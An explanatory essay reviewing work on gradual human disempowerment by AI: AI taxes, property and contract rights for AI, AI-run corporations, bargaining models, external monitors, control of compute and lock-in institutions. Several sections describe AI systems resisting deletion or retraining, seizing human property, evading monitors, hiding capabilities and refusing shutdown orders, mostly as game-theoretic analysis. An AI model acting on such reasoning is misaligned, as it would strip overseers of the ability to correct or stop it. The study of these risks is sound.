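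Governments in oil monarchies have often spent oil money on their citizens, partly to reduce demands for democracy. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Even the oil monarchies, then, do not show that people become poor once a state stops needing them. Their citizens receive some of the surplus without choosing who governs them, which resembles relative disempowerment more than ruin.

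Judging by the oil evidence, money that governments can collect without their citizens' help seems to make dictatorships last longer, at least in some places since about 1980, and it has not generally destroyed established democracies. However, oil money has never replaced a government's soldiers and officials, so this evidence cannot show how a democracy would fare if AI replaced them as well as supplying the revenue.

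### Votes, AI advocates and public resistance

People could still have influence through the vote even if the state no longer needed their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they turn out at elections. The same could be true of a whole population living on dividends or public payments.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voting rights last only while someone has a reason to respect them. As people contribute less, a government loses less by weakening their rights. Pensioners are also protected because they are a minority among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Still, a leader who wanted to cancel an election would need police and soldiers to cooperate. Control of automated forces is therefore especially important, because a leader with machines that obey any order would no longer have to persuade police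 and soldiers.

AI could also make it much easier for citizens to defend themselves. An AI advocate could read every bill, notice a clause that weakened a household's rights and help the household organise with thousands of others. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their own remedies. But even an excellent complaint achieves little if the official who receives it has no reason to act. Advocates therefore look most useful while votes, courts and public opinion still affect what governments do, and citizens could use them during that time to preserve this influence.

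Kulveit and colleagues doubt that seeing the change coming would be enough to stop it, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on changing policy and public opinion. They add that if only some countries held back from replacing people, the most powerful economies could be the ones whose people had the least power. They therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and think lasting success would require international coordination.

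In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the social mechanisms that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023, striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

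The conflict could also divide people. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose income or closest relationships depend on AI, opposing groups that have lost their jobs or independence to it. Europe, China and the United States already regulate AI differently and may follow separate paths. In what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", fear of advanced AI might transform society before the technology arrives and lead people to redirect or prevent it.

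This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment would be smooth, but it does less to undermine the claim that disempowerment could happen, as Jedlička partly acknowledges. The machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, and a government that crushes a revolt can emerge stronger. Kulveit and colleagues discuss unrest but expect AI surveillance and automated forces to contain it. Resistance therefore seems likely to matter most while strikes still halt production and police can still refuse orders. It is uncertain whether people would resist early enough, because the first stages might bring rising incomes and better public services.

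*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) explains how a government might see the problem and still neglect it. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises before slower, larger dangers. Suppose a ministry employs twenty analysts to study how much of the economy people still control. It moves ten of them to flood response, then five more to a banking scare, and the rest leave because nobody lets them finish anything. Meanwhile, officials hand more decisions to AI because consulting people is slow. When they want to take these decisions back, nobody in the ministry knows how to make them, and the AI systems are still pursuing priorities that people set decades earlier.

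Sahoo simulated this process and found that human capacity fell past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest AI decisions and reserving some attention for important problems delayed this to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers come from how the model's parts interact and are not forecasts for any real government. In the model, decline is the normal result of institutions responding to their incentives. Jedlička's movements could change those incentives, since a mass protest would turn a slow danger into a visible crisis.

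Estimates of the overall danger remain personal judgements. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and say it could plausibly end in extinction. They quote Critch, who in 2024 put an additional 50 percent chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AGI and dying out as a result. He placed most of this probability between 2030 and 2040. His figure covers extinction through causes such as pollution, resource depletion and war, so it leaves out futures in which people survive comfortably without power.

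### Taxing AI before the state stops needing people

Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to tax AI use while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. They propose a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies usually charge for. If a customer's use costs $1 and the tax rate is 10 percent, the company owes 10 cents. The customer's country would collect the tax wherever the data centre was, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

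They prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on the number of calculations a model performs. If a company halved the calculations its model needed to produce the same website, it would pay half as much tax on calculations, even though the model replaced just as much human work. Its tax on tokens would stay the same.

The tax would be difficult to collect because a company could report fewer tokens than it sold, and models also use reasoning tokens that auditors cannot see. Under the proposal, the cloud company running the model would first compare the reported figures with its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet made the first two methods reliable. Companies that ran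 freely available models on their own computers might avoid the tax altogether.

Other governments might also object. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone. To avoid discouraging innovation, they would exempt smaller companies and might phase the tax in only once AI profits became very large. The law would therefore have to survive years of lobbying before it raised much money.

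The tax also suits an earlier stage of automation, before AI runs nearly everything. It applies to AI services that people buy, but not to those that businesses buy from one another, so it could miss the AI-run organisations behind the drift in ownership if they traded mainly among themselves. Irwin and colleagues deliberately limit the proposal to a period when people are still the main consumers.

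Even a perfectly enforced tax would secure only the surplus, not control over the goals. It could pay for hospitals or a basic income, but a government that relied on it would be in much the same position as the oil states after 1980. To keep setting the goals too, citizens would need some power over the proceeds that did not depend on the government's goodwill, and they would need to secure it before the government stopped depending on their work.

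Sahoo's remedies are meant to protect people's ability to govern. Constitutions would keep crises from using up the budgets of institutions that work on long-term dangers, and would require a supermajority to change those budgets. People would have to deliberate over the most important decisions even when AI could decide faster, partly to stay in practice. Limits on corporate political spending and on flows of money between sectors would make it harder for a loss of control in one part of society to spread to the others.

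These measures would have to survive competition. A country that takes a month over decisions its rivals make in a minute may lose business or military strength, so it could keep the rule only for decisions where speed matters less or where its rivals agreed to wait too. The protected institutions would also need real authority. If ministers could ignore their analysts' warnings, people would still know how to govern but lack the power to do it. And a budget that only a supermajority can change may protect the priorities of the generation that wrote it, although Sahoo also warns against locking in old values.

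## Whether property and contract rights for AI systems would protect human property

A government that no longer needed its citizens might still enforce their property rights, in which case the household could keep its stake in the data centre without any political influence. But in an economy run by AI agents, courts could protect that stake only if the agents cooperated. Several writers think the agents would be more likely to cooperate if the law also protected AI systems' property.

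### Why both sides might attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it and the company may delete or retrain it at will. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent, which would be worth much more. The AI has an equally strong reason to resist, because it could not pursue its old goals after being deleted or retrained. Police and soldiers would probably take the company's side, so the AI's enemies could include people in general.

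Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between people and misaligned AI. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. People's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
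|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI faces the same choice, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In this game, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

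The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking a peaceful opponent brings more than staying peaceful, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought less than 3,000, peace would be an equilibrium too. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. The model also applies only to AI of moderate power, since people could switch off a weak system and a very strong one would have little to fear from them.

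Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under narrow conditions. Suppose the AI obeys, people make it work mostly for them, and the two sides share the 5,000. People have to leave the AI more than 1,000, or it will attack. They have to keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better by leaving the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack them. A split of 3,500 for people and 1,500 for the AI meets both conditions. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 3,999, no split would meet both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything the AI gains from it comes out of their share.

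### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. These rights depend on one another, because an AI gains nothing from a payment that its owner can confiscate, and it cannot bargain freely with somebody who may lawfully destroy it. With all three, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could make either side pay for breaking the deal. They propose this instead of a contract in which people and AI agree not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

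In the model, each trade brings each side 3, and the two sides keep trading until one attacks. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5,000, but only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than an attack brings.

This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but strong enough discounting defeats the argument. If γ is again the weight on the next round, here the next trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − γ). That is more than 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades makes peace the better choice.

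The more often the two sides trade, the less patient they need to be for peace to benefit them more than conflict. With one trade a month, they would have to value next year's gains at more than about 99.3 percent of this year's. With 1,000 trades a year, 55 percent would be enough.

War remains an equilibrium even when both sides would gain more from peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, an AI should trade only if it puts the chance of a human attack below 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, the threshold rises to about 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems. Giving up that control would be a sacrifice, and therefore good evidence that people wanted peace.

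They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither study involved a group that would soon have nothing to offer the other.

Salib and Goldstein make an exception for an AI that needs nothing from people and could defeat them while losing almost nothing, since it would have no reason to keep trading. They think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because comparative advantage could give even an AI far more capable than people a reason to hire them. But they accept, as Noah Smith does, that this reason disappears if people need whatever the AI is shortest of, such as energy. Since the gains from trade fall as AI becomes independent of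 people, trade protects people least in a fully automated economy.

Rights could also help an AI reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to these rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve itself without human oversight or buy political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. The penalty would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to escaping control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves. An AI with property has something a court can take away, so these duties would have more force than threats against an AI that expects to be deleted anyway.

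### Law for a world that does not need workers

Hanson prefers shared law to shared values, and this preference does not depend on people being useful, because the retirees he imagines need only neighbours who respect their property. He hoped robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people. Robots could then respect people's ownership of a concert hall even if they had no interest in music.

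Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why AI agents might leave human property alone. Everything in Alaska except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because people everywhere would wonder whose property was next, and would work and invest less. If AI agents robbed people, each agent would have the same worry about its own property. That worry could deter them even if they did not like people, fear them or trade with them.

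Assadi does not think property depends on human instincts, either. Many hunter-gatherers expected a skilled hunter to share his kill and punished him if he refused. If secure property is mainly a way for large economies to coordinate, AI agents might want it too.

Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and ended private trade between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan's interview with him on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot account for the whole decline.

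The example also shows the limits of his argument. The Bolsheviks expected confiscation to succeed and went ahead. Lenin retreated within a few years, but the old factory owners did not get their fortunes back. AI agents could make the same mistake, and people would not recover their property just because the agents later regretted taking it.

Property rights might also encourage companies to build aligned AI. If an AI could refuse to work without pay, its developer could recover the training cost only if the AI chose to hand over some of its wages. Filan asked in an earlier episode whether this rule would amount to a pause in AI development. Assadi answers that it would do so only if alignment were hard, and that the law could let developers keep a share of an AI's earnings. If developers could always build AI that gave its wages away, people would have little need for property law to protect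 them. Assadi expects the first such systems to be easy to align but thinks later generations will drift away from their makers' values. Property law would then gradually replace alignment as people's main protection.

Supporters of legal freedom for AI also argue that such freedom would reduce deception. An AI that wants paperclips could get a job, invest its wages and buy them openly, so it would have less reason to hide what it wanted. But some agents will gain by secretly breaking the law, whatever it prohibits. The same AI might get even more paperclips by evading taxes or dumping waste in a river, and it would have a reason to hide that.

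Others compare people in this future to today's pensioners. Workers pay taxes to support old people they have never met, mostly because paying is easier than emigrating or breaking the law. AI agents might accept a modest tax for the same reason, although they might leave or rebel if the rate were 99 percent. The tax would need enforcers who could make refusing to pay harder than paying, and once AI agents ran the economy and its police, those enforcers would mostly have to be other AI agents.

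### Whether AI agents could rob only people

Filan objects that robbing humans in an economy run by AI agents would not have the economic effects that robbing Alaskans would. Property rights are useful because they encourage work and investment, but in this future humans would do no useful work. AI agents could take a family's savings and agree not to rob anyone who still worked.

Assadi replies that the agents doing useful work today will eventually become obsolete. An agent may know that newer ones will replace it and that it will then live on its savings, as people do. It should therefore oppose a rule that lets agents rob anyone who has stopped working.

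A simple calculation shows how much AI agents' fear of later losing their own property could protect human property. Suppose people own a fraction h of all property and AI agents own the rest. If the agents took people's property and divided it in proportion to what they already owned, each agent's wealth would be multiplied by 1 / (1 − h). Suppose the robbery also raised an agent's chance of later losing everything from zero to d. The agent would then be worse off on average only if d were greater than h.

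If people owned 90 percent of everything, agents would be deterred from taking it only if they saw a more than 90 percent risk of losing their own property next, whereas a risk of just over 1 percent would be enough if people owned 1 percent. That fear could protect a small human share, such as a family's allowance, but it would do little to protect human ownership of most of the economy.

The fear also depends on AI continuing to improve. Filan imagines a case where agents that will never become obsolete do 60 percent of all work and weaker AI systems do the rest. Assadi thinks that if the top agents robbed people, the weaker ones might strike, demand higher wages or threaten to destroy the computers they run on. Filan points out that the top agents could seize those computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answers that small, cheap models may always be better suited to some repetitive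 jobs, so the top agents would still need them.

If AI systems could upgrade themselves forever, none of them would risk becoming obsolete. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too. Filan expects upgrading people to be harder, because developers can design AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains did not evolve to be.

The agents could also rob only humans and leave all AI systems alone. Assadi doubts that they would choose this division, since most ways to divide the world into two groups never lead to war. He thinks that denying AI systems rights would make it more likely, and notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. He also doubts that AI systems will coordinate perfectly. Two of them might build a third to enforce a treaty, but one could hide a flaw in it. That seems right, but the agents could rob people without perfect coordination, as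 long as enough powerful agents expected the others to follow a simple rule.

Assadi notes that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better than he is at organising people and drafting contracts. But Amazon operates under courts and police that it does not control, so the comparison is less reassuring for a world in which AI agents supply the courts and police.

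People's treatment of animals is another test. Filan asks why people kill pigs if stronger beings might one day treat people the same way. Assadi answers that pigs cannot make agreements or respect anyone else's rights. He adds that most people have never considered how future AI might treat them, while AI agents will know that more capable successors are coming. But people who work on AI risk have certainly considered this possibility, and Filan believes that most of them still eat meat.

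### What conquerors took

Powerful societies have often robbed weaker ones, but Assadi argues that they rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. He also recounted a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. In these examples, the conquered kept some of their property but lost control of their government.

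Aboriginal Tasmanians fared much worse. Rising seas had cut their island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived around 1800. The settlers killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and removed the survivors to a colony where most of them died. Some families descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters survived.

Assadi thinks AI agents would be less likely to treat people the way the settlers treated the Tasmanians, because the Tasmanians had no legal system in common with the settlers, no central authority that could negotiate with them, and far less advanced technology. If many kinds of AI develop gradually within human companies, people and AI will share a legal system long before the technological gap between them becomes that large. But Filan expects the gap to become that large eventually, and people would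 then have to rely on the shared law.

The Cherokee had signed treaties with the United States, taken up modern farming and adopted a similar form of government. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because tribes further west had less reason to trust American offers and the wars with them became more costly. It may have been irrational for the country as a whole, but the settlers who took the land did not bear most of those costs.

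AI agents might likewise benefit as a group from respecting human property but fail to restrain some of their members. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of attempting expropriation. If 200 groups of agents each independently had that chance, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would try. The first theft could also make others more likely, since there would be less trust left to protect. Assadi hopes that the other agents would punish thieves to preserve the system.

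Even the policy that Assadi considers economically rational would have taken most of the Cherokee's land. Thomas Jefferson wanted tribes to adopt modern farming so that they would need much less land, perhaps a tenth as much in Assadi's example. They would have given up the rest in a partly forced sale. Assadi does not claim that this was just.

Taking some of one group's property need not frighten other owners. After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan forced landlords to sell farmland cheaply to their tenants, and all three economies then grew quickly. Investors could see that the reforms applied to farmland and not to factories. AI agents could try to limit a seizure just as clearly to land owned by humans.

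The destruction a war would cause would still give people some protection. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect to get 40 percent of the original resources from war on average, so each prefers any peace that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the AI can expect 72 percent from war and people can expect 8 percent. The AI then prefers peace only if people keep less than 28 percent. If people legally owned 60 percent, the AI could credibly demand more than half of their share.

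Assadi expects wars, revolutions and some expropriation to continue. He told Filan that, as a rough personal guess, the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would be about 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These estimates exclude the chance that people survive but lose much of what they own.

### Companies that AI runs and people own

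To punish an AI, a court would first have to find it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in AI agents based on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can establish which was responsible.

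Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It could own property, sign contracts and be sued like an ordinary company, but AI agents would run it. It would need identifiable human owners, who would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate. Without that certificate, no agent's actions would legally count as the A-corp's. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, for example to sign contracts below a certain value.

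A court could then trace a harmful contract to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp would pay damages from its own assets, and the owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Damages would leave the manager with fewer resources for its own goals, so it would have a reason to be careful even if it did not care about the law. It would also have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that gave control to agents with different goals would tend to lose money and disappear.

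Human ownership partly answers the worry that such entities would end up owning the economy. Any wealth an A-corp accumulated would legally belong to people, and a government would know whom to tax. But legal ownership is not enough if the owners cannot get any money out. If an A-corp never paid a dividend and its owners could not replace its manager, it would be like the AI-run organisations whose growing share of capital could crowd people out.

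The incentives that Arbel and colleagues rely on could make this more likely. They expect AI managers to guard their A-corps' assets because the managers need those assets for their own goals. Such a manager would count a dividend to the household as a loss. Competition would also favour A-corps that reinvested more of their profits. To keep the surplus, people would need a right to regular payments and a way to cancel a manager's certificate if it refused to pay. Both would have to work against managers much more capable than their owners.

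### Who would own the surplus

Full property rights for AI would weaken the household's position further. Its agent currently earns 40 units after costs and pays them all to the household. If the agent owned its wages, the household would receive only rent for its share of the data centre. If that rent were 10 units, the agent would keep the other 30 and could spend them on goals the household did not choose. It could also reinvest them, so its share of the economy would grow while the household lived on its rent.

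Assadi accepts this outcome. In his proposal, people could own land, data centres and other companies but not the AI systems themselves. He expects AI to control most property eventually, with or without formal rights, because it will earn more than people and invest its earnings.

Giving AI systems rights therefore involves a trade-off between keeping the peace and collecting the surplus. If the agent keeps 5 of its 40 units, the family receives 35, but the agent has little to lose by rebelling. Raising the agent's share to 35 gives it much more to lose but leaves the family only 5. Taxes cannot avoid this problem, because an AI that loses nearly all its income to tax also has little reason to protect the legal system. The trade-off is worst for the systems that most need restraining, because a well-aligned agent would keep the peace without being paid.

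The property people own today may also turn out to be worth little. Some investors hope that a few shares in an AI company will eventually entitle them to a fraction of everything it acquires, perhaps even whole galaxies. Sceptics reply that a share is only a claim that somebody has to enforce. No court would be strong enough to stop an AI that could settle a galaxy, or a small group that controlled such an AI, from ignoring the company's list of shareholders.

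Assadi's argument does not fully establish that property and contract rights for AI systems would protect human property. Even if AI agents need secure property, they do not need today's owners to keep theirs. They could take human shareholdings once, draw up a new list of owners and respect that list from then on. The existing list has an advantage because everybody already knows it. To replace it, agents would have to agree on another, and each would want a larger share for itself.

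Shares held today are therefore most likely to matter if many AI systems gain power slowly and none can dominate the others. If one system suddenly became much stronger than the rest, it would not need the others' agreement. Assadi estimates a 5 to 10 percent chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce such a system.

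## Rules and commitments that could outlast human leverage

While AI agents still depend on people, they could promise to go on respecting human property after that dependence ends. People would have good reason to doubt the promise, because the agents could later get better terms by breaking it, and by then perhaps nobody could stop them. This is a commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

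Mohseni takes the idea from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who studied why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Suppose two countries dispute a region worth 100. Country A is stronger now, but Country B will be stronger in ten years. If A attacks today, it has a 70 percent chance of winning. The war would destroy a fifth of the region's value, so A can expect 56 and B 24. If A waits, B will be able to make it settle for 20. Both would prefer a peaceful deal in which A keeps 60 and B gets 40. But nobody can hold B to that deal once it is stronger, so A attacks.

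### A halt that leaves both sides worse off

Mohseni applies this to AI with a two-period version of the bargaining model. In the first period, the AI still partly depends on people. People can then keep the current terms by halting the transition to more capable and independent AI, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt the transition if they expect the later terms to leave them with less than they have now.

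An example with mostly the same numbers as Mohseni's shows how a halt can hurt both sides. The AI in this example cares nothing for people. At first it has a capability of 2, an independence of 0.2 and little bargaining power. People get about 62 percent of all resources. Later it has a capability of 100, an independence of 0.9 and nearly all the bargaining power, so people get only 5 percent, the minimum that keeps them working. Resources in human hands also become more productive between the two periods, so people need a smaller share to be as well off.

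| What happens | Human share of resources | Human payoff | AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People halt the transition | 62% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| They continue without a binding promise | 5% | 0.39 | 95 |
| They continue with a binding promise of 20% | 20% | 0.86 | 80 |

Without a binding promise, people halt, because halting gives them 0.84 and continuing gives them 0.39. The AI then makes less than 1 unit instead of 80, and people miss a slightly better deal. The AI would promise them 20 percent to avoid this, but they have no reason to believe it, because once it is stronger it can make 95 units by breaking the promise. Mohseni proves that if the AI could bind itself, people would never halt when some later split would be better for both sides.

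An AI would have to care a great deal about people to make binding itself unnecessary. Mohseni tried many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. With an alignment of zero, people halted at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of the combinations. The share rose to 86 percent at an alignment of 0.8, was still 43 percent at 0.99, and reached zero only at about 0.998. Moderate alignment makes halts more common because the AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose by letting it grow stronger. These percentages are shares of the combinations Mohseni tried, not estimates of how likely a halt is.

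In the model, people are one party that can halt whenever it likes, but in practice many companies and governments would have to stop together. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic advocated a pause in June 2026, but only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country agreed to stop under the same conditions. A developer that stops alone leaves its rivals free to build the more independent AI, so people's bargaining position worsens anyway. People could lift a halt once they had a way to hold AI systems to a promise. Mohseni also advises against a rule that halts AI based on capability alone, because capable systems, including aligned ones, would then have a reason to hide their capabilities.

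### Why early terms are worth more

The two sides bargain over a binding promise, so its terms depend on who is stronger when they make it. In the example, people who negotiate while they can still halt have no reason to accept less than about 19 percent of later resources. The AI would do better than under a halt even if it promised them 99 percent. If people wait until the second period, the AI will not give them more than 10 percent, because it can make 90 units without their help.

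The drawback of setting terms early is that people would have to write them before they knew what a fully automated economy was like. A guaranteed share of output would probably hold up better than a fixed sum of money, as with a basic income. Either way, the deal would have to bind a party that might later be able to outwit whoever enforced it.

### Promises inside the machine

Developers could try to build the promise into the AI, so that it leaves people their share without anyone forcing it to. Mohseni counts this constraint as a form of alignment. It might be easier to achieve than general concern for people, since even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could treat the promised 20 percent as untouchable. People would also have to be able to verify the constraint before it could persuade them to call off a halt.

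*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long AI-run institutions could last, gives reasons to think that verification might eventually work better on machines than on people. Developers can test an AI in many simulated situations, including ones that tempt it to misbehave, and might one day be able to read its thoughts directly. Most human officials, by contrast, also care about their own status or survival, whatever their job requires. But the study treats alignment as unsolved and concludes only that developers could probably solve it with enough time and effort.

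A constraint must also pass from each AI to its successors. If the paperclip AI designs its own replacement, it has a reason to leave out a constraint that cuts its output by a fifth, unless the constraint covers replacements too. Anyone who can retrain the AI can also remove the constraint, so it might protect the public from the AI but not from the company that owns it.

### Monitors from outside

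People could also appoint monitors to catch systems that break the promise. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that misaligned systems cannot spread among the monitors. Human inspectors would meet this condition but would struggle to follow agents that work far faster than they do. AI monitors from another developer could keep up, but people would have to trust them.

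A monitor may be easier to trust than the agent it watches, because its job can be much narrower. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using supervisors that know less about the task than the agent does. They might not be able to tell whether each decision was wise, but they could block catastrophic ones. An institution could also frequently reset AI systems to a well-tested state, so their values have little time to change.

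The household could use a monitor that checks only whether the monthly payment arrives and whether any contract gives away the family's stake in the data centre. People could test such a simple system thoroughly. The agent could still evade it, such as by exaggerating its running costs so that there was less to pay out. The monitor can also only raise the alarm, so someone else has to confiscate the agent's assets or switch it off.

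### Who holds the switch

People could switch off a cheating agent if they controlled the machines it ran on. This leverage would last longer than a threat to do a fixed amount of damage. If output depends on computing power, a government that can shut down a tenth of all computers can remove about a tenth of output, however capable AI becomes.

In the earlier bargaining example, people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. If they could credibly threaten to stop more than a tenth of output, an acceptable split would be possible even if AI no longer needed them. They would still need the bargaining power to get that split.

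Countries would have to exercise this control jointly, since an AI that one country cut off could otherwise buy chips from another. They would also have to decide who could order a shutdown. If two countries both had to agree, AI agents could block a shutdown by winning over either one. If either country could act alone, it could use the threat of a shutdown against the other country as well as against AI. The public would benefit only if the governments involved shared their leverage.

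The arrangement would last only as long as people could physically shut the AI agents down. In a fully automated economy, AI agents would run the power stations and chip factories, and probably guard the data centres too. A government that wanted to cut the power would have to give the order to an AI agent, which might refuse. Countries could keep human crews at a few crucial sites and accept the extra cost. Even then, people might hesitate to shut the agents down, because that would also stop the income they live on.

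### Institutions that could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make possible a more ambitious device, an AI-run institution that pursues the same values for millions or even trillions of years. The paper says little about whether anyone would want to create one.

The institution would first have to preserve its founders' values. Today, founders leave written rules that later officials have to interpret. An AI-run institution could instead store an AI system that understood what the founders wanted and could judge cases they had never considered. It might even store a human mind as software. Digital error correction would keep the stored system exact. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of every bit and once a year corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year, the chance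 that two go wrong in the same year is about three in a trillion. Keeping copies in many places would protect against local disasters.

The AI systems doing the institution's daily work would keep learning, and their values might change in the process. Before an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the question.

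Voting among AI systems could protect against random changes in their values. If each of 11 systems independently had a 10 percent chance of having drifted, there would be about a 0.03 percent chance that most of them had. But a vote would not help if the same experience had changed them all in the same way. A very cautious institution could keep its systems away from any idea that might change their values. In the extreme case, this would end progress in philosophy and technology.

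The institution would also have to defend itself. The study's hypothetical institution has uncontested economic and military power, much like Bostrom's singleton. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power. It could also stop them from escaping into unclaimed parts of space. According to the study, such an institution could last if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

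AI systems would be the enforcers from the beginning, so the outcome would depend on whether they had the right values when they took over. Mohseni writes that binding institutions "move the alignment question to the enforcer". That version of the question might be easier to answer, because people could spend years testing a single group of systems while they still had leverage. If there were no dominant enforcer, every AI with substantial resources would have to care about people, or the less caring ones would outgrow the rest. But if people were wrong about a dominant enforcer's values, nobody would be strong enough to correct the mistake.

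The founders would also have to choose what to preserve. If they fixed a list of goals, later generations might receive the surplus but could not set the goals. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that an institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk, but it gives democratic decision-making as an example of a value to preserve. It also notes that an institution's values could depend on the decisions of certain people, so that nothing else could change them. An enforcer of this kind could protect people's votes and property and leave all other goals open to change, which is close to what a lasting power-sharing arrangement requires. It would still have to decide whether a vote expressed what people wanted or what AI systems had persuaded them to want.

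The study suggests that values might also stabilise without a dominant institution if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying of old age, anyone could cheaply align AI with any goal, and AI systems were equally good at gaining power whatever their goals. The last condition is close to the strategy-stealing assumption, and it would fail if agents that valued growth for its own sake had an advantage.

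### Limiting competition

People could try to remove that advantage by restricting competition. Christiano noted that a large majority can stop a minority from using a strategy instead of copying it. This matters most when people cannot or will not copy the strategy, such as threatening to destroy the world or burning galaxies for speed. A majority could ban the creation of agents that only want to grow, cap how fast any agent may grow or copy itself, and limit military build-ups and the settlement of space.

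A cap on copying would be useful even if monitoring were poor, because it would give people much longer to notice that something was wrong. If every copy required a licence that took a year to obtain, altered agents that needed 131 generations to become half of the population would take 131 years to do so. But agents that ignored the cap would gain an even larger advantage over those that obeyed it, so somebody would have to find secret copies.

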